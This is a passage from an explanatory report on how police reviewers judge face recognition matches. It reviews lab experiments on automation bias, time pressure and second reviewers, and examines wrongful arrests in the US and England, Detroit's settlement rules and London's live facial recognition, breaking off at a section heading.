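A police reviewer normally knows that the software has reported a match. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) measured how such knowledge affects people's judgements. They gave 376 volunteers 12 difficult pairs of face photographs on paper and analysed the answers of 343, after excluding people who failed a check with celebrity faces. Some volunteers saw only the photographs. Others also saw a label reading "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or from another person. In fact the researchers had assigned the labels so that half were wrong.

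Without a label, volunteers mistook 19% of the pairs of different people for the same person. This rose to 25% when the label read "same person" and fell to 17% when it read "different people". Labels from a human had almost the same effect as labels from a computer, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's identifications (18%) than a computer's (8%).

*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, an earlier experiment with invented labels, also found that wrong labels lowered accuracy. It suggested that labels might draw people's attention away from the faces. Howard and colleagues tested this with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two kinds of case apart from how much evidence they want before they say "yes". Volunteers with labels could tell true pairs from false ones about as well as those without, but the labels changed how much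 resemblance they required before answering "same". If this holds for police reviewers, telling them to look more carefully will do little, because labels do not stop them from examining the faces.

The rise from 19% to 25% is modest, but the labels were wrong half the time, so people had little reason to trust them. Software with a long record of being right might influence people more. The quality of the picture also matters. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that people relied more on the algorithm when masks hid part of the face. Neither experiment gave volunteers any facts about a case. An investigator who knows that the candidate has a shoplifting conviction, or that a colleague already suspects him, has further reasons to see a resemblance.

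Carragher and Hancock used a more realistic system. In five online experiments, people judged 84 pairs of faces without help and then another 84 with a computer's verdict on the screen. A real face recognition program had got every pair right, so the researchers created errors by reversing its answers on the pairs closest to its threshold. They truthfully told participants how often the resulting system was right.

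In the first experiment, the system was right on 97.6% of pairs. Volunteers were right on 75% without its help and 83.5% with it, still far below the system alone. The average volunteer using the system got about 14 of the 84 pairs wrong, while the system got only two wrong, so at least 12 of the volunteer's mistakes came from overruling a correct answer. Volunteers also accepted some of the system's errors. When it wrongly matched two different people's faces, volunteers' accuracy on those pairs was about 15 percentage points lower than without its help, although this figure comes from only two pairs.

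The researchers then made a system that erred only on easy pairs, which at least 89% of people had judged correctly on their own. Volunteers scored 83%, below the system's 90.5%, although the researchers had expected them to correct these obvious errors and beat it. Volunteers' accuracy on the easy pairs fell when the system's verdict was wrong.

Overall accuracy counts a rejected true match and an accepted false match as equal mistakes. In an investigation, rejecting a true match loses a lead, while accepting a false one can put an innocent person in a cell. A reviewer who rejects many correct matches can therefore still be worth having if they also stop most of the wrong ones, so the experiments do not show that a police force would do better without reviewers. They are evidence against the assumption that a person will at least catch obvious errors.

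People also did not follow the computer blindly. When Carragher and Hancock gave them a system that was right only 55% of the time, their accuracy did not change, even when the instructions said only that the system was right on "most" trials. Reviewers can easily notice that a system is unreliable when it errs on nearly half its cases, but they have little chance to learn the weaknesses of one that errs once in a thousand.

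Results are mixed on whether showing reviewers the similarity score helps them judge when to doubt the software. Carragher and Hancock found that adding a score made no difference to accuracy. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) also found no gain in accuracy. In its experiments, 110 Londoners judged 160 pairs, of which only 10% showed two different people. Those who saw only a verdict of "match" or "mismatch" were more biased towards answering "same" than those who saw a score, and they became just as confident about borderline pairs as about clear ones.

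Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend showing the score. They had rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, with the threshold at 0.5, and explained this to the volunteers, whereas police software often uses scales that mean nothing to an officer. The system in the experiment also made no errors, so the experiment could not show whether a score helps people catch false matches. A score might make false matches between close lookalikes harder to catch, since two strangers who scored far above the threshold would look like an especially safe match.

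### Time limits, long sessions and rare errors

In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, Fysh and Bindemann (2017) imitated a passport queue. Eighty students compared 200 pairs of photographs in five blocks, with an average of 10, 8, 6, 4 or 2 seconds for each pair. A gauge on the screen showed whether they were keeping up, and they could spend longer on a hard pair if they made up the time on others. Only 15 of the 200 pairs showed different people.

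Students were less accurate with time limits of 4 and 2 seconds than with 10. At 2 seconds, they correctly identified only 58% of the pairs that showed different people. Performance also changed over the session, whichever time limit came first. The share of different-person pairs that students identified correctly fell from 74% in the first block to 53% in the last, while the share of same-person pairs rose from 66% to 81%. They could still tell the two kinds of pairs apart about as well as before, but they had become more inclined to answer "same".

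At the target speeds, the five blocks took about 20 minutes, which is as long as European rules let an airport screener inspect X-ray images without a break. Fysh and Bindemann cite earlier work in which regular rest breaks did not prevent a similar decline. In *Matching Faces Against the Clock*, Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues (2016) found the same drift among 40 students even when half the pairs showed different people, so it is not only a response to mismatched pairs being rare.

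People miss more mismatched faces when mismatches are rare. Mueller and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed nearly half of the mismatched pairs when these made up 10% of the total, compared with a quarter when they made up half. Later researchers found the same effect in professionals. How far it applies to the police depends on how they search. A system with a strict threshold sends reviewers mostly true matches, and they may come to expect nothing else. An investigator who searches without a threshold sees mostly wrong faces, so the rarity of mismatches is less of a problem than how closely the wrong faces resemble the right one.

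Time pressure could also make reviewers rely more on the software. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) tested this in an online experiment that showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds each. After each pair disappeared, people judged whether the faces matched, saw the answer of a system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer.

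The system's verdict raised people's average accuracy from 65% to 79%. People changed their answer on 17.7% of face pairs after a 2-second view and on 14.8% after 10 seconds. The rates differed partly because people's first answers were worse after 2 seconds, so they disagreed with the system more often.

The system was wrong on six pairs for each person, or 774 cases in all. In 138 of these, the person switched from a correct answer to the system's wrong one. People who had been guessing did so in 33% of cases and people who had been "definitely" sure in 7%. Hua and colleagues had expected people to switch more often under time pressure. Accuracy on these pairs fell by 44% of its original level after a 2-second view and by 31% after 10 seconds, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each person saw only two system errors at each time limit, so the experiment could easily have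 missed a real effect of time pressure. The volunteers also could not look at the faces again, as a reviewer at a desk could.

People tend to accept a weaker resemblance when the system has labelled a pair a "match", when the session is long, and when most pairs in the queue are genuine matches. Planting false matches in the queue and giving reviewers immediate feedback might counteract this better than reminding them to concentrate, because it shows them that some pairs are of different people, but these experiments did not test it.

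### Why a second reviewer helps less than expected

The obvious safeguard is a second opinion, which the EU's AI Act requires for some face matches. If one reviewer accepts 21% of difficult false matches, and two must agree before anyone acts, only about 4% (0.21 × 0.21) would seem to get through, assuming the reviewers' errors are independent.

This is true only if the two reviewers err independently. With faces, the second reviewer is usually much more likely to be fooled if the first was, because some pairs of strangers look much more alike than others. On the hardest pair of strangers in one half of Carragher and Hancock's test, only 33% of people working without help answered correctly. Two people judging that pair separately would both accept it 45% of the time. On the easiest pairs, about 97% were right, and two people would both be fooled about once in a thousand times.

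Let *m* be the average share of reviewers who accept a false match, and *s* the standard deviation of that share from one pair to another. Then, for two reviewers who never communicate,

share of false matches that both accept = *m*² + *s*²

Suppose 2% of reviewers accept each false match in one half of the set, and 40% accept each one in the other half. The average is still 21%, but *s* is 0.19 and both reviewers accept 8% of the false matches, nearly twice the simple estimate. In the extreme case, every reviewer accepts the same 21% of the pairs and rejects the rest, so the second reviewer catches nothing that the first one missed.

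A shared match notice makes this worse because it biases both reviewers in the same direction. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, the label "same person" raised the share of strangers accepted from 19% to 25%. Even if the two reviewers' errors were otherwise independent, this would raise the share that both accept from 3.6% to 6.3%. Telling the second reviewer that a colleague has confirmed the match adds another label, and labels from people had as much influence as labels from computers. Howard and colleagues cite a study by Dowsett and Burton in which pairs did better than individuals, but the pairs did no better than their stronger member, or fell short of what independent errors would predict.

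Requiring a second reviewer to confirm each match also means missing more true matches. If each reviewer independently recognises 67% of them, both will confirm only 45%. The real loss would be smaller, because some photographs of the same person look like different people to nearly everyone, so the two reviewers will often miss the same matches. An agency that requires two confirmations should still expect to lose more leads than with one.

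The agency can make the two judgments more independent by hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second. Hiding the software's verdict is harder, because reviewers know that the queue contains only pairs the software matched. The agency could mix in pairs the software rejected, so that reviewers could not assume a match. It should also keep each person's first answer. Hua and colleagues had volunteers record their own judgment before seeing the software's verdict, and the volunteers still sometimes abandoned a correct answer afterward.

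Carragher and Hancock cite research in which a weighted average of separate human and software judgments was more accurate than either alone. In ordinary review, the judgments are not separate, because one person sees the software's answer and then decides.

### Candidate lists

All the experiments so far used single pairs of faces. An investigator who searches a gallery often gets a list of possible matches, and each extra face on the list adds another chance of picking the wrong person.

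White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, used commercial software and real passport photographs to produce lists of eight similar faces for each probe image. Carragher and Hancock report that people in the study found the right adult in only 44% of the lists that contained that person. When the person was absent, people correctly rejected the whole list about 45% of the time and chose the wrong person the rest of the time.

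Reviewers who are fairly good at judging single pairs of faces can still often accept a stranger from a list of candidates. If a reviewer has a 10% chance of accepting each of eight strangers, and the chances are independent, the probability of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. Longer lists should lead to more errors, and Carragher and Hancock cite a study in which both novices and professional reviewers made more errors as the list grew.

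Software has improved since 2015, and the National Physical Laboratory's tests suggest that it now nearly always ranks the right person first if that person is in the gallery. When the person is absent, better software may return closer lookalikes, so a force has good reason to keep candidate lists short and set a threshold that lets a search return nobody.

### Experience, training and selection

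Experience on the job does not seem to be enough to prevent errors. The passport officers in the candidate-list study checked an average of 60 lists a day at work, yet they did no better than untrained students. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. On other tests, they did no better than students or the general population.

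Officers' scores varied widely around the averages. Carragher and Hancock report that scores in that study ranged from 57%, close to guessing, to 95%. White and colleagues found that neither length of experience nor training explained who did well. Giving the work to the longest-serving staff may therefore not improve accuracy.

Some results are more encouraging. Mueller and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Wirth and Carbon in which German passport officers outperformed novices. Officers who had served longer did worse, possibly because the benefit came from their initial training and then faded. The content of training also matters. Edakoth and colleagues cite an experiment in which novices became more accurate after researchers told them to focus on particular facial features instead of the whole face.

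According to Mueller and colleagues, two groups reliably do much better than average: professional facial examiners, who may spend weeks or months on a single case, and super-recognisers, who have an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. Howard and colleagues cite evidence that super-recognisers are better at telling faces apart and demand a closer resemblance before they answer "same" on difficult pairs, a useful habit where a false match can lead to an arrest.

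Even expert examiners need time to compare faces. Hua and colleagues cite a study in which examiners, like novices, did worse when they saw faces for 2 seconds instead of 30. An examiner's laboratory results are therefore a poor guide to how well they would do with a glance in the street. In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, volunteers caught 79% of difficult false matches. The researchers expect that trained examiners would catch more, but they did not test any.

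Choosing people by a test is probably more promising than relying on rank or asking for volunteers. In the experiments by Mueller and colleagues, people's estimates of their own accuracy were only weakly related to their actual accuracy. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* also supports testing, because the gap between the best and worst officers was far wider than the gap between officers and students. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* describes a version of the candidate-list task, built from 17,607 Australian passport photographs to find out which staff should do the work and how to select them. A police force could build a similar test with its own software and the kind of images its officers handle. The test would need many more than 12 pairs for each person, or much of the ranking would be due to luck.

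## Arrests that followed a wrong face match

Detectives usually learn that a match was false only after an arrest, when the suspect or a lawyer shows that the suspect was somewhere else. Evidence about reviewers' mistakes in real investigations therefore comes largely from wrongful arrests. Most of the details come from lawsuits, which give the arrested person's account, and the officers often decline to comment. This evidence also excludes every false match that an officer rejected.

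### Robert Williams, Detroit

In October 2018, a thief took watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. Five months later, an image examiner at the Michigan State Police searched the state's photo database for a match to a still from the shop's security video. The software returned an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams. Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* in 2020 that the examiner's document to Detroit police carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and not probable cause for an arrest.

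The Detroit police could have checked where Williams had been that day. Instead they put his photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to an investigator from the shop's security contractor. She had seen the theft only on video, so all she could do was repeat the examiner's comparison of a poor image with a licence photograph. She picked Williams, and the police got a warrant.

*The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) recounts that police arrested Williams in front of his family in January 2020 and showed him two pictures from the video after a night in custody. "No, this is not me," he said. According to Hill, one detective then told the other that the computer must have got it wrong. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody. The detectives saw the problem as soon as they compared him with the pictures in person, which an officer could have done months earlier by visiting his home.

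### Robert Dillon, Florida

On 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave with him. In August 2024, police arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, which is more than 300 miles away. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, represents him in a lawsuit against the city, two officers and the sheriff. This account follows the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026). No court has yet tested its allegations.

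A police officer used a phone to photograph the security video on the restaurant's computer screen. The ACLU believes these photographs, which show a face turned away from the camera and partly in shadow, became the probe image. Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search and emailed the result to Officer Scott O'Connell, who led the investigation. O'Connell's notes describe the result as "a 93% match on facial features".

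That figure is a similarity score, not a probability. The sheriff's office also had access to a state gallery that held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. A program that wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons would return about 38 strangers each time it searched a gallery of that size.

| Person | What they had | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Sergeant Walters | The probe image and the search results | Sent O'Connell one name and a percentage, apparently with no warning about the image or the other candidates |
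| Officer O'Connell | The video, a statement that the suspect was a regular customer, Dillon's denial, and a check of number plate cameras that found neither of his vehicles in the county | Requested a warrant without mentioning the last three |
| The restaurant's manager | A memory of the customer, about ten weeks old | Picked Dillon from six photographs and wrote that she was "100%" sure |
| O'Connell's supervisors | Access to the case file | Did not review the match, the line-up or the warrant request |
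| Judge London Kite | A written summary reporting the 93% match and the manager's choice | Signed the warrant the day after O'Connell requested it |
| The arresting deputy | The warrant, and denials from Dillon and his wife | Arrested him, saying that it was Jacksonville's investigation |

O'Connell had plenty of time. He requested the warrant seven and a half months after he received the match, and the case file has no entries for the last six of those months. He also had more information than most reviewers get. Dillon told him by phone the day the match arrived about having a scar from hairline to nose, which O'Connell could have looked for in the video. The ACLU believes the suspect ordered his food online or through an app, which would probably have left a payment record, phone number or email address. It alleges that O'Connell never asked for any of these.

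The judge had much less information. The warrant request did not include where Dillon lived, that the suspect was a regular, or that the manager had been too busy to see everything. A judge can question what is in the file but is unlikely to notice a number plate check that the officer left out.

Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October 2024, 59 days after the arrest. Dillon's photographs probably remain in the gallery, where any future search can return them. A different police agency had already used a face search to pick him out as a suspect in a bar altercation in April 2023.

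### Angela Lipps, Tennessee

In April and May 2025, someone used a fake US Army identity card to take thousands of dollars from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran a picture of the suspect through Clearview AI, a commercial service with more than 60 billion images collected from websites and social media. It matched the picture to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee.

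Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, later said that his department had taken "additional investigative steps independent of AI", according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*. Charging documents show that, as one of these steps, a Fargo detective compared the match with Lipps's driving licence photograph and social media. More photographs of Lipps would probably show the same resemblance, so this comparison was not independent evidence. Nobody from the Fargo police contacted her before the arrest.

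News reports put her time in jail at anywhere from five to six months. According to the dates in Particle.news' *Fargo Facial Recognition Misidentification Jailed Tennessee Woman for Nearly Six Months*, US Marshals arrested her on 14 July 2025 and the case ended 163 days later, on 24 December, which is a little over five months. She spent the first 108 days in a Tennessee jail waiting for transfer. Tennessee had charged her with being a fugitive from North Dakota, and a court handling such a transfer generally checks whether the prisoner is the person named in the warrant, not whether the warrant names the right person.

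Her lawyer, Jay Greenwood, cleared her with ordinary bank records, which showed purchases in Tennessee at the times of the fraud in North Dakota (Gall, 2026). Police could have started the same check with a phone call in June, but they first interviewed her on 19 December, after Greenwood had found the records. The case was over five days later.

Lipps sued the city and Detective Lucas Heck in September 2026, alleging malicious prosecution and a violation of her civil rights. The city declined to comment. Zibolski had admitted in March that his department made errors, and he apologised to the community but not to Lipps, according to Ratanpal (2026) in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*. Her lawyers say they have asked for a statement that she had no part in the fraud but have not received one.

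In the Lipps and Dillon cases, one agency ran the search and another made the decision. Warnings and doubts about a match can get lost between the two. In an earlier bank fraud case in Maryland, described by Yu and Wessler of the ACLU, a bank's investigator sent the suspect's picture to an email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. The investigator told police in one county that the name came from facial recognition software, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties were told only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, so they had no way to know that the identification came from software and needed to be treated with caution. Williams spent six months in jail.

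### Alvi Choudhury, England

English police can arrest a suspect without a warrant if their suspicion is reasonable and they have a good reason for the arrest, so a false match can put someone in a cell without a prosecutor or judge reviewing it. In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton on suspicion of a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city about 100 miles away that he said he had never visited. They held him for nearly ten hours.

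The *Guardian* reported in February that Thames Valley Police had matched a picture of the burglar to Choudhury's custody photograph, which police had taken in 2021 during an earlier wrongful arrest. Choudhury said the man in the video looked about ten years younger than him and had no beard.

In its defence, Thames Valley Police said that the arrest rested on the investigating officers' own visual assessment, made after the software had reported the match. That check failed when the officers compared two faces that the software had already matched and accepted the match. A reported match also swayed volunteers in the experiment by Howard and colleagues. A call to Choudhury's employer, or a request for his phone's location, would have tested something other than his face.

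### Why a line-up repeats the software's mistake

The police in Detroit and Jacksonville Beach did seek a second opinion, by showing a photo line-up to someone who had never seen the software's result. In this long-established test, police place the suspect's photograph among several "fillers", people they know to be innocent, and see whom the witness picks. If the suspect is innocent and looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, a mistaken witness is as likely to pick any one of the fillers as the suspect.

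A face search breaks this condition because the software picks the candidate for his resemblance to the culprit. Police then pick fillers who resemble the candidate, and they will usually look less like the culprit than he does. Even if the candidate is innocent, his face still fits the witness's memory better than the others. The ACLU says the witness's choice "does not corroborate" the match but "merely repeats it".

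The effect can be put in numbers. Let *g* be the chance that the witness picks the suspect if he is guilty, and *i* the chance if he is innocent. Then

odds of guilt after the pick = odds before × (*g* ÷ *i*)

In an invented example, witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time, so *g* is 60%. When the suspect is innocent and nothing makes him stand out, 40% of witnesses pick somebody, spread evenly over six photographs, so *i* is about 6.7%. A pick then multiplies the odds of guilt by nine, which raises the probability of guilt from 50% to 90%. If the innocent suspect is instead a close lookalike found by software, and witnesses pick him 45% of the time, a pick multiplies the odds by only 1.33 and raises the probability from 50% to 57%. The true percentages will vary with the witness and the likeness. If the lookalike is as convincing as the culprit, *g* equals *i* and a pick does not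 change the probability of guilt.

A witness's confidence does not make the identification reliable. The manager in Jacksonville Beach had seen the suspect several times and wrote that she was certain. She may well have been honest and careful, since the photograph in front of her was probably the closest to the man she remembered. More accurate software would not necessarily help, because it may find an even closer lookalike.

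Yu and Wessler count at least seven people whom police wrongly arrested after line-ups of this kind. In other cases, including Kimberlee Williams's, an officer compared the photographs and no witness took part. In both checks, a person judges whether the candidate looks like the culprit, but the software has already established that resemblance and nothing more.

Police can avoid the problem by finding independent evidence before they hold the line-up. If the suspect's phone was near the scene, or his fingerprint was on the counter, the case no longer depends on a resemblance. Police could also choose fillers who look as much like the culprit as the suspect does, perhaps from further down the candidate list. This would give the witness a harder and fairer test, but one of those fillers might be the real culprit, so police could no longer assume that every filler was innocent.

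### "Only a lead"

Police forces generally answer that their rules already forbid arrests based on a match alone. Jacksonville Beach's written policy described results as "strictly investigative leads". The sheriff of Jacksonville, T.K. Waters, said he would probably throw an officer out of his office for offering a face recognition hit as probable cause. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs Florida's shared face search system, said in a statement to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026), "Facial recognition results are never 'matches'." It added that its training was clear and that liability rested solely with any officer who made an arrest based on such results.

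This argument has some merit. Police follow up many tips that turn out to be wrong, and nobody proposes to ban tips. A wrong lead that takes an hour to disprove does little harm if someone checks it. In all four cases, an officer could have cleared the suspect with routine work, whatever the software had returned.

But a face match differs from most tips, such as a name phoned in by a neighbour, because the software has searched millions of people for the one who looks most like the culprit. A witness may pick that person from a line-up because of the resemblance, even if he is innocent, so a line-up can hardly test the match. The Jacksonville Beach policy did not explain this. It instructed officers to act on the agency's "own identity determination" but did not specify what evidence would count, so O'Connell had no standard in the policy for what else he needed to find before asking for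 a warrant. The ACLU argues that an officer could reasonably have read the wording as permission to rely on a line-up.

It also becomes hard to tell who is responsible. Pinellas blamed the officer. Jacksonville Beach police said that all warrant requests go to the State Attorney's Office and that the decision was "solely" that office's. The deputy who made the arrest told Dillon that it was "all Jacksonville". Pinellas's reply fits Green's warning that human oversight lets an agency shift blame to an individual official, but here agencies also shifted blame to other agencies.

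In January 2025, the *Washington Post* published a review of how well police follow the rule that a face match is only a lead. Its reporters found 23 police departments with detailed records of their use of face recognition. Fifteen had arrested people identified by the software despite having no independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against the department's own policy.

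Fifteen of the 23 departments broke the rule at least once, but this does not mean that 65% of arrests lacked independent evidence. The 23 were not a random sample, since most forces keep no such records, and those that document their searches may be more careful. Not all the people arrested were innocent. The review does show that the lapse in Jacksonville Beach was common, and that a written rule did little to prevent it.

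### How many wrongful arrests there have been

The ACLU's list is the longest available. In April 2026, Yu and Wessler named fourteen people whom US police had wrongly arrested after a false match, beginning with Nijeer Parks in New Jersey in February 2019. By July, the ACLU had added a fifteenth, Jalil Richardson of North Carolina, whom the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office held for nearly three months over a car theft. Neither list includes Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose lawsuit in Kentucky drew national attention in November, so the total is at least sixteen.

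Other counts are lower. Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification* called Lipps at least the ninth American victim. At about the same time, the ACLU was calling her case the twelfth, according to KVRR's *ACLU says police need to put in more work to their investigations*. The counts differ partly because old cases keep coming to light and partly because definitions vary. A count can leave out Kimberlee Williams because the detectives who sought her arrest did not run the search themselves. It can also include Willie Lynch, who is not on the list of fourteen. Police in Jacksonville arrested Lynch in 2015 over a $50 drug sale. He maintained that the software had matched the wrong man, but he could not get the records he needed to challenge it.

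Cases can take years to become public. The ACLU gives the month of arrest and the month of the first public report for twelve people. The gap ranges from two months, for Randal Quran Reid in Georgia, to almost five years, for Kimberlee Williams, and is more than nine months in half of the cases. The number of known cases from any recent year is therefore bound to rise.

Many cases may never become public. A suspect may not learn that police used face recognition software, because warrant requests don't always mention it. In Maryland, Williams's lawyers say the police concealed its use from the court. Someone who spends one night in a cell may prefer to forget the arrest, and an innocent person may plead guilty to a minor charge to get out of jail.

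Calculating the share of false matches that reviewers catch requires knowing how many they received, so even a complete count of wrongful arrests would not be enough. Sixteen wrongful arrests could result from 1,000 false matches if officers rejected 98.4% of them, or from 20 if they rejected 20%. US police publish no data that would distinguish these cases. Dividing the arrests by all searches would not help much, since most searches may produce no lead, and a search that finds the right person gives the reviewer no error to catch.

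The cases are more useful for showing which errors reviewers let through, some of which were obvious. Yu and Wessler note that Michael Oliver, arrested in Detroit, had tattoos covering his arms and the suspect did not. Trevis Williams, arrested in New York, was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the man police wanted. Police arrested Parks before they had the results of DNA and fingerprint tests that would have pointed to someone else. In the laboratory, reviewers mostly fail on faces that look alike. These officers had information that volunteers in an experiment never see, about the body, the place or the forensic evidence, and did not use it.

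### What the judge decided in Kentucky

In 2024, police in Florence, Kentucky, were looking for a man who had tried to cash a fraudulent cheque. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a picture from the bank's camera through face recognition software and identified Osorio, who lived in Nebraska. Uniting Now (2026) reports in the newsletter article *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* that the search also returned a Facebook profile in another man's name. If so, the software had matched one face to two apparently different people, which was a warning to the detective that at least one match was wrong. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank.

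Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing, asked the court to dismiss the case, but District Judge S. Chad Meredith refused on 6 November 2026. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (quoted in ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). He also refused, at this stage, to grant qualified immunity, which protects American officials from being sued for damages unless they violated a clearly established right.

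When deciding a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Meredith therefore did not find that Kilmer relied on the software alone, or that he owes Osorio anything. Kilmer can dispute the facts and raise immunity again once both sides have produced their evidence. A district court's ruling does not bind other courts, though they may find its reasoning persuasive.

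The judge also saw "good reason" to believe that Osorio's warrant would not have been issued if Kilmer had fully explained how he reached his conclusion. This point may matter more to other forces than the sentence about AI, because it places the duty to disclose how a match came about on the officer who knows. Dillon's lawyers make a similar complaint about what O'Connell left out.

The ruling leaves open whether a line-up built around a match counts as corroboration. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after such a line-up in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. A face search on video from a petrol station had produced her photograph, and the victim had picked her from the line-up. Judge Judith Levy dismissed her suit against the officer in August 2025. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition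 Arrest* (2025), Levy said the officer was not immediately aware of evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out. Her lawyer planned to appeal.

The two decisions are compatible. Osorio says that Kilmer had only a match, while the officer in Detroit also had a victim's identification. But an officer who reads them together might conclude that a quick line-up gives legal protection, even though it may add almost nothing to the evidence.

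### Detroit after the settlement

Detroit closed this gap by changing its own rules. In June 2024, it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit, paying him $300,000 and accepting limits that a federal court can enforce for four years:

- Police may not arrest someone on a face match alone, or on a match followed by a line-up.
- They may not put a candidate from a face search in a line-up unless independent and reliable evidence already links that person to the crime.
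- Officers must have training on the technology, including its risks and its higher rate of false matches for people of colour.
- The department must audit its cases since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

The second rule is the most useful. It would have stopped the line-up in Williams's own case, because the police had nothing except the match. It also lets a supervisor ask what other evidence there was and check the answer, which an instruction to "treat the match as a lead" does not. Indiana has since put a similar restriction on arrests into state law.

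Detroit had already restricted face searches to violent crimes and home invasions in 2019. That limit would have ruled out a search for a watch thief, but it still allowed the search in Woodruff's case because carjacking is a violent crime.

The audit covers warrants whether or not the suspect complained, so it could find cases missing from the public counts because the person never hired a lawyer or spoke to a reporter. It would miss false matches that officers rejected, unless the department kept a record of those too.

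Face recognition searches in Detroit have reportedly fallen by 91% since 2023. The most natural explanation is that detectives run fewer searches when a result no longer leads quickly to an arrest. If so, the rules have eliminated many of the searches that detectives used to run instead of investigating. But the comparison starts before the settlement, so the settlement cannot explain any earlier decline. Changes in crime or staffing could also explain some of the decline. Detectives might also get names from elsewhere, as Fargo's did from West Fargo and Maryland's did from a bank, and a count of Detroit's own searches would miss those. The figure also does not show how many offenders went unidentified because nobody ran a search, which a police chief would want to know.

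The ACLU's lists, which run to July 2026, include no wrongful arrest in Detroit since Woodruff's. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Detroit had three known wrongful arrests from 2019 to 2023, or 0.6 a year. At that rate, the expected number in the two years after the settlement would be 1.2, and the chance of seeing none would be about 30% if the arrests occurred independently. If police ran 91% fewer searches and each carried the same risk as before, the expected number would be about 0.1, and the chance of none would be about 90%. The lack of listed arrests therefore cannot show that Detroit's officers have become better at rejecting false matches, because they may be receiving far fewer of them. An arrest made in 2025 might also not have been reported yet.

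Fewer searches protect people in Detroit who resemble a suspect, whatever the reason for the decline. Another city deciding whether to copy the rules would also want to know how many searches Detroit still runs, how many produced a candidate, how many candidates officers dropped for lack of independent evidence, and how many of those dropped candidates turned out to be innocent.

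## Live facial recognition on London streets

The detectives in Florida and North Dakota had weeks or months to check a face match. In live facial recognition, an officer has to decide before the person disappears into the crowd, but has the advantage that the person is there to answer questions. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) publishes results for each deployment, so outsiders can estimate part of what this quick check achieves.

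### From the camera to the conversation

The Met usually works from a van fitted with cameras, puts up signs to warn the public, and loads a watchlist made for that operation. In 2026 most watchlists held between 17,000 and 19,000 entries, according to the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). In places the Met classes as crime hotspots, the watchlist can include five categories of people, which Met policy ties to types of offence or to court orders, as William Page explains on the law blog Inforrm.

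An alert then goes through these stages:

1. The software compares each passing face with the watchlist. If no score reaches the threshold, it deletes the biometric data and blurs the face on the screen.
2. If a score reaches the threshold, the software sends an alert with the two pictures, the one from the camera and the one from the watchlist.
3. An officer compares the pictures and decides whether they show the same person.
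4. The officer decides whether to speak to the person.
5. After the conversation, the officer arrests the person, takes some other action or lets them go.

In the UK government's *Police Use of Facial Recognition Guide* (2025) and written evidence published by the UK Parliament, an officer judges whether an alert is reasonable before deciding whether to approach the person. The Met's policy sets the alert threshold at 0.6 or higher, and officers typically use 0.64 (Jacques, 2025, *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*). Every deployment in the 2026 record used 0.64.

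The officer in the street and the operator at the screen can both take part in the comparison. Immigration Enforcement's *IE Facial Recognition Policy*, whose definitions follow police usage, gives the decision to the officer, "supported, as needed," by the operator. A Metropolitan Police leaflet also leaves it to an officer at the scene to decide whether to speak to the person. The operator is therefore an adviser, and this wording does not require two separate verdicts.

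None of these documents sets a minimum time for the officer to compare the faces. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers ten metres in about seven seconds and twenty in about fourteen, which gives a rough idea of the time available. In that time the officer has to notice the alert, compare two small pictures and find the right person in the crowd. In the experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, students who had two or four seconds per pair of faces were less accurate than those who had ten.

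An officer who is unsure about a match can still walk over and ask. This makes a hasty comparison less dangerous than it would be in an investigation, but it also gives the officer a reason to stop people on weak evidence. Letting a wanted man walk away may be a serious failure, whereas a mistaken conversation takes a few minutes of the officer's time and the passer-by bears the other consequences.

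### What observers saw in the early trials

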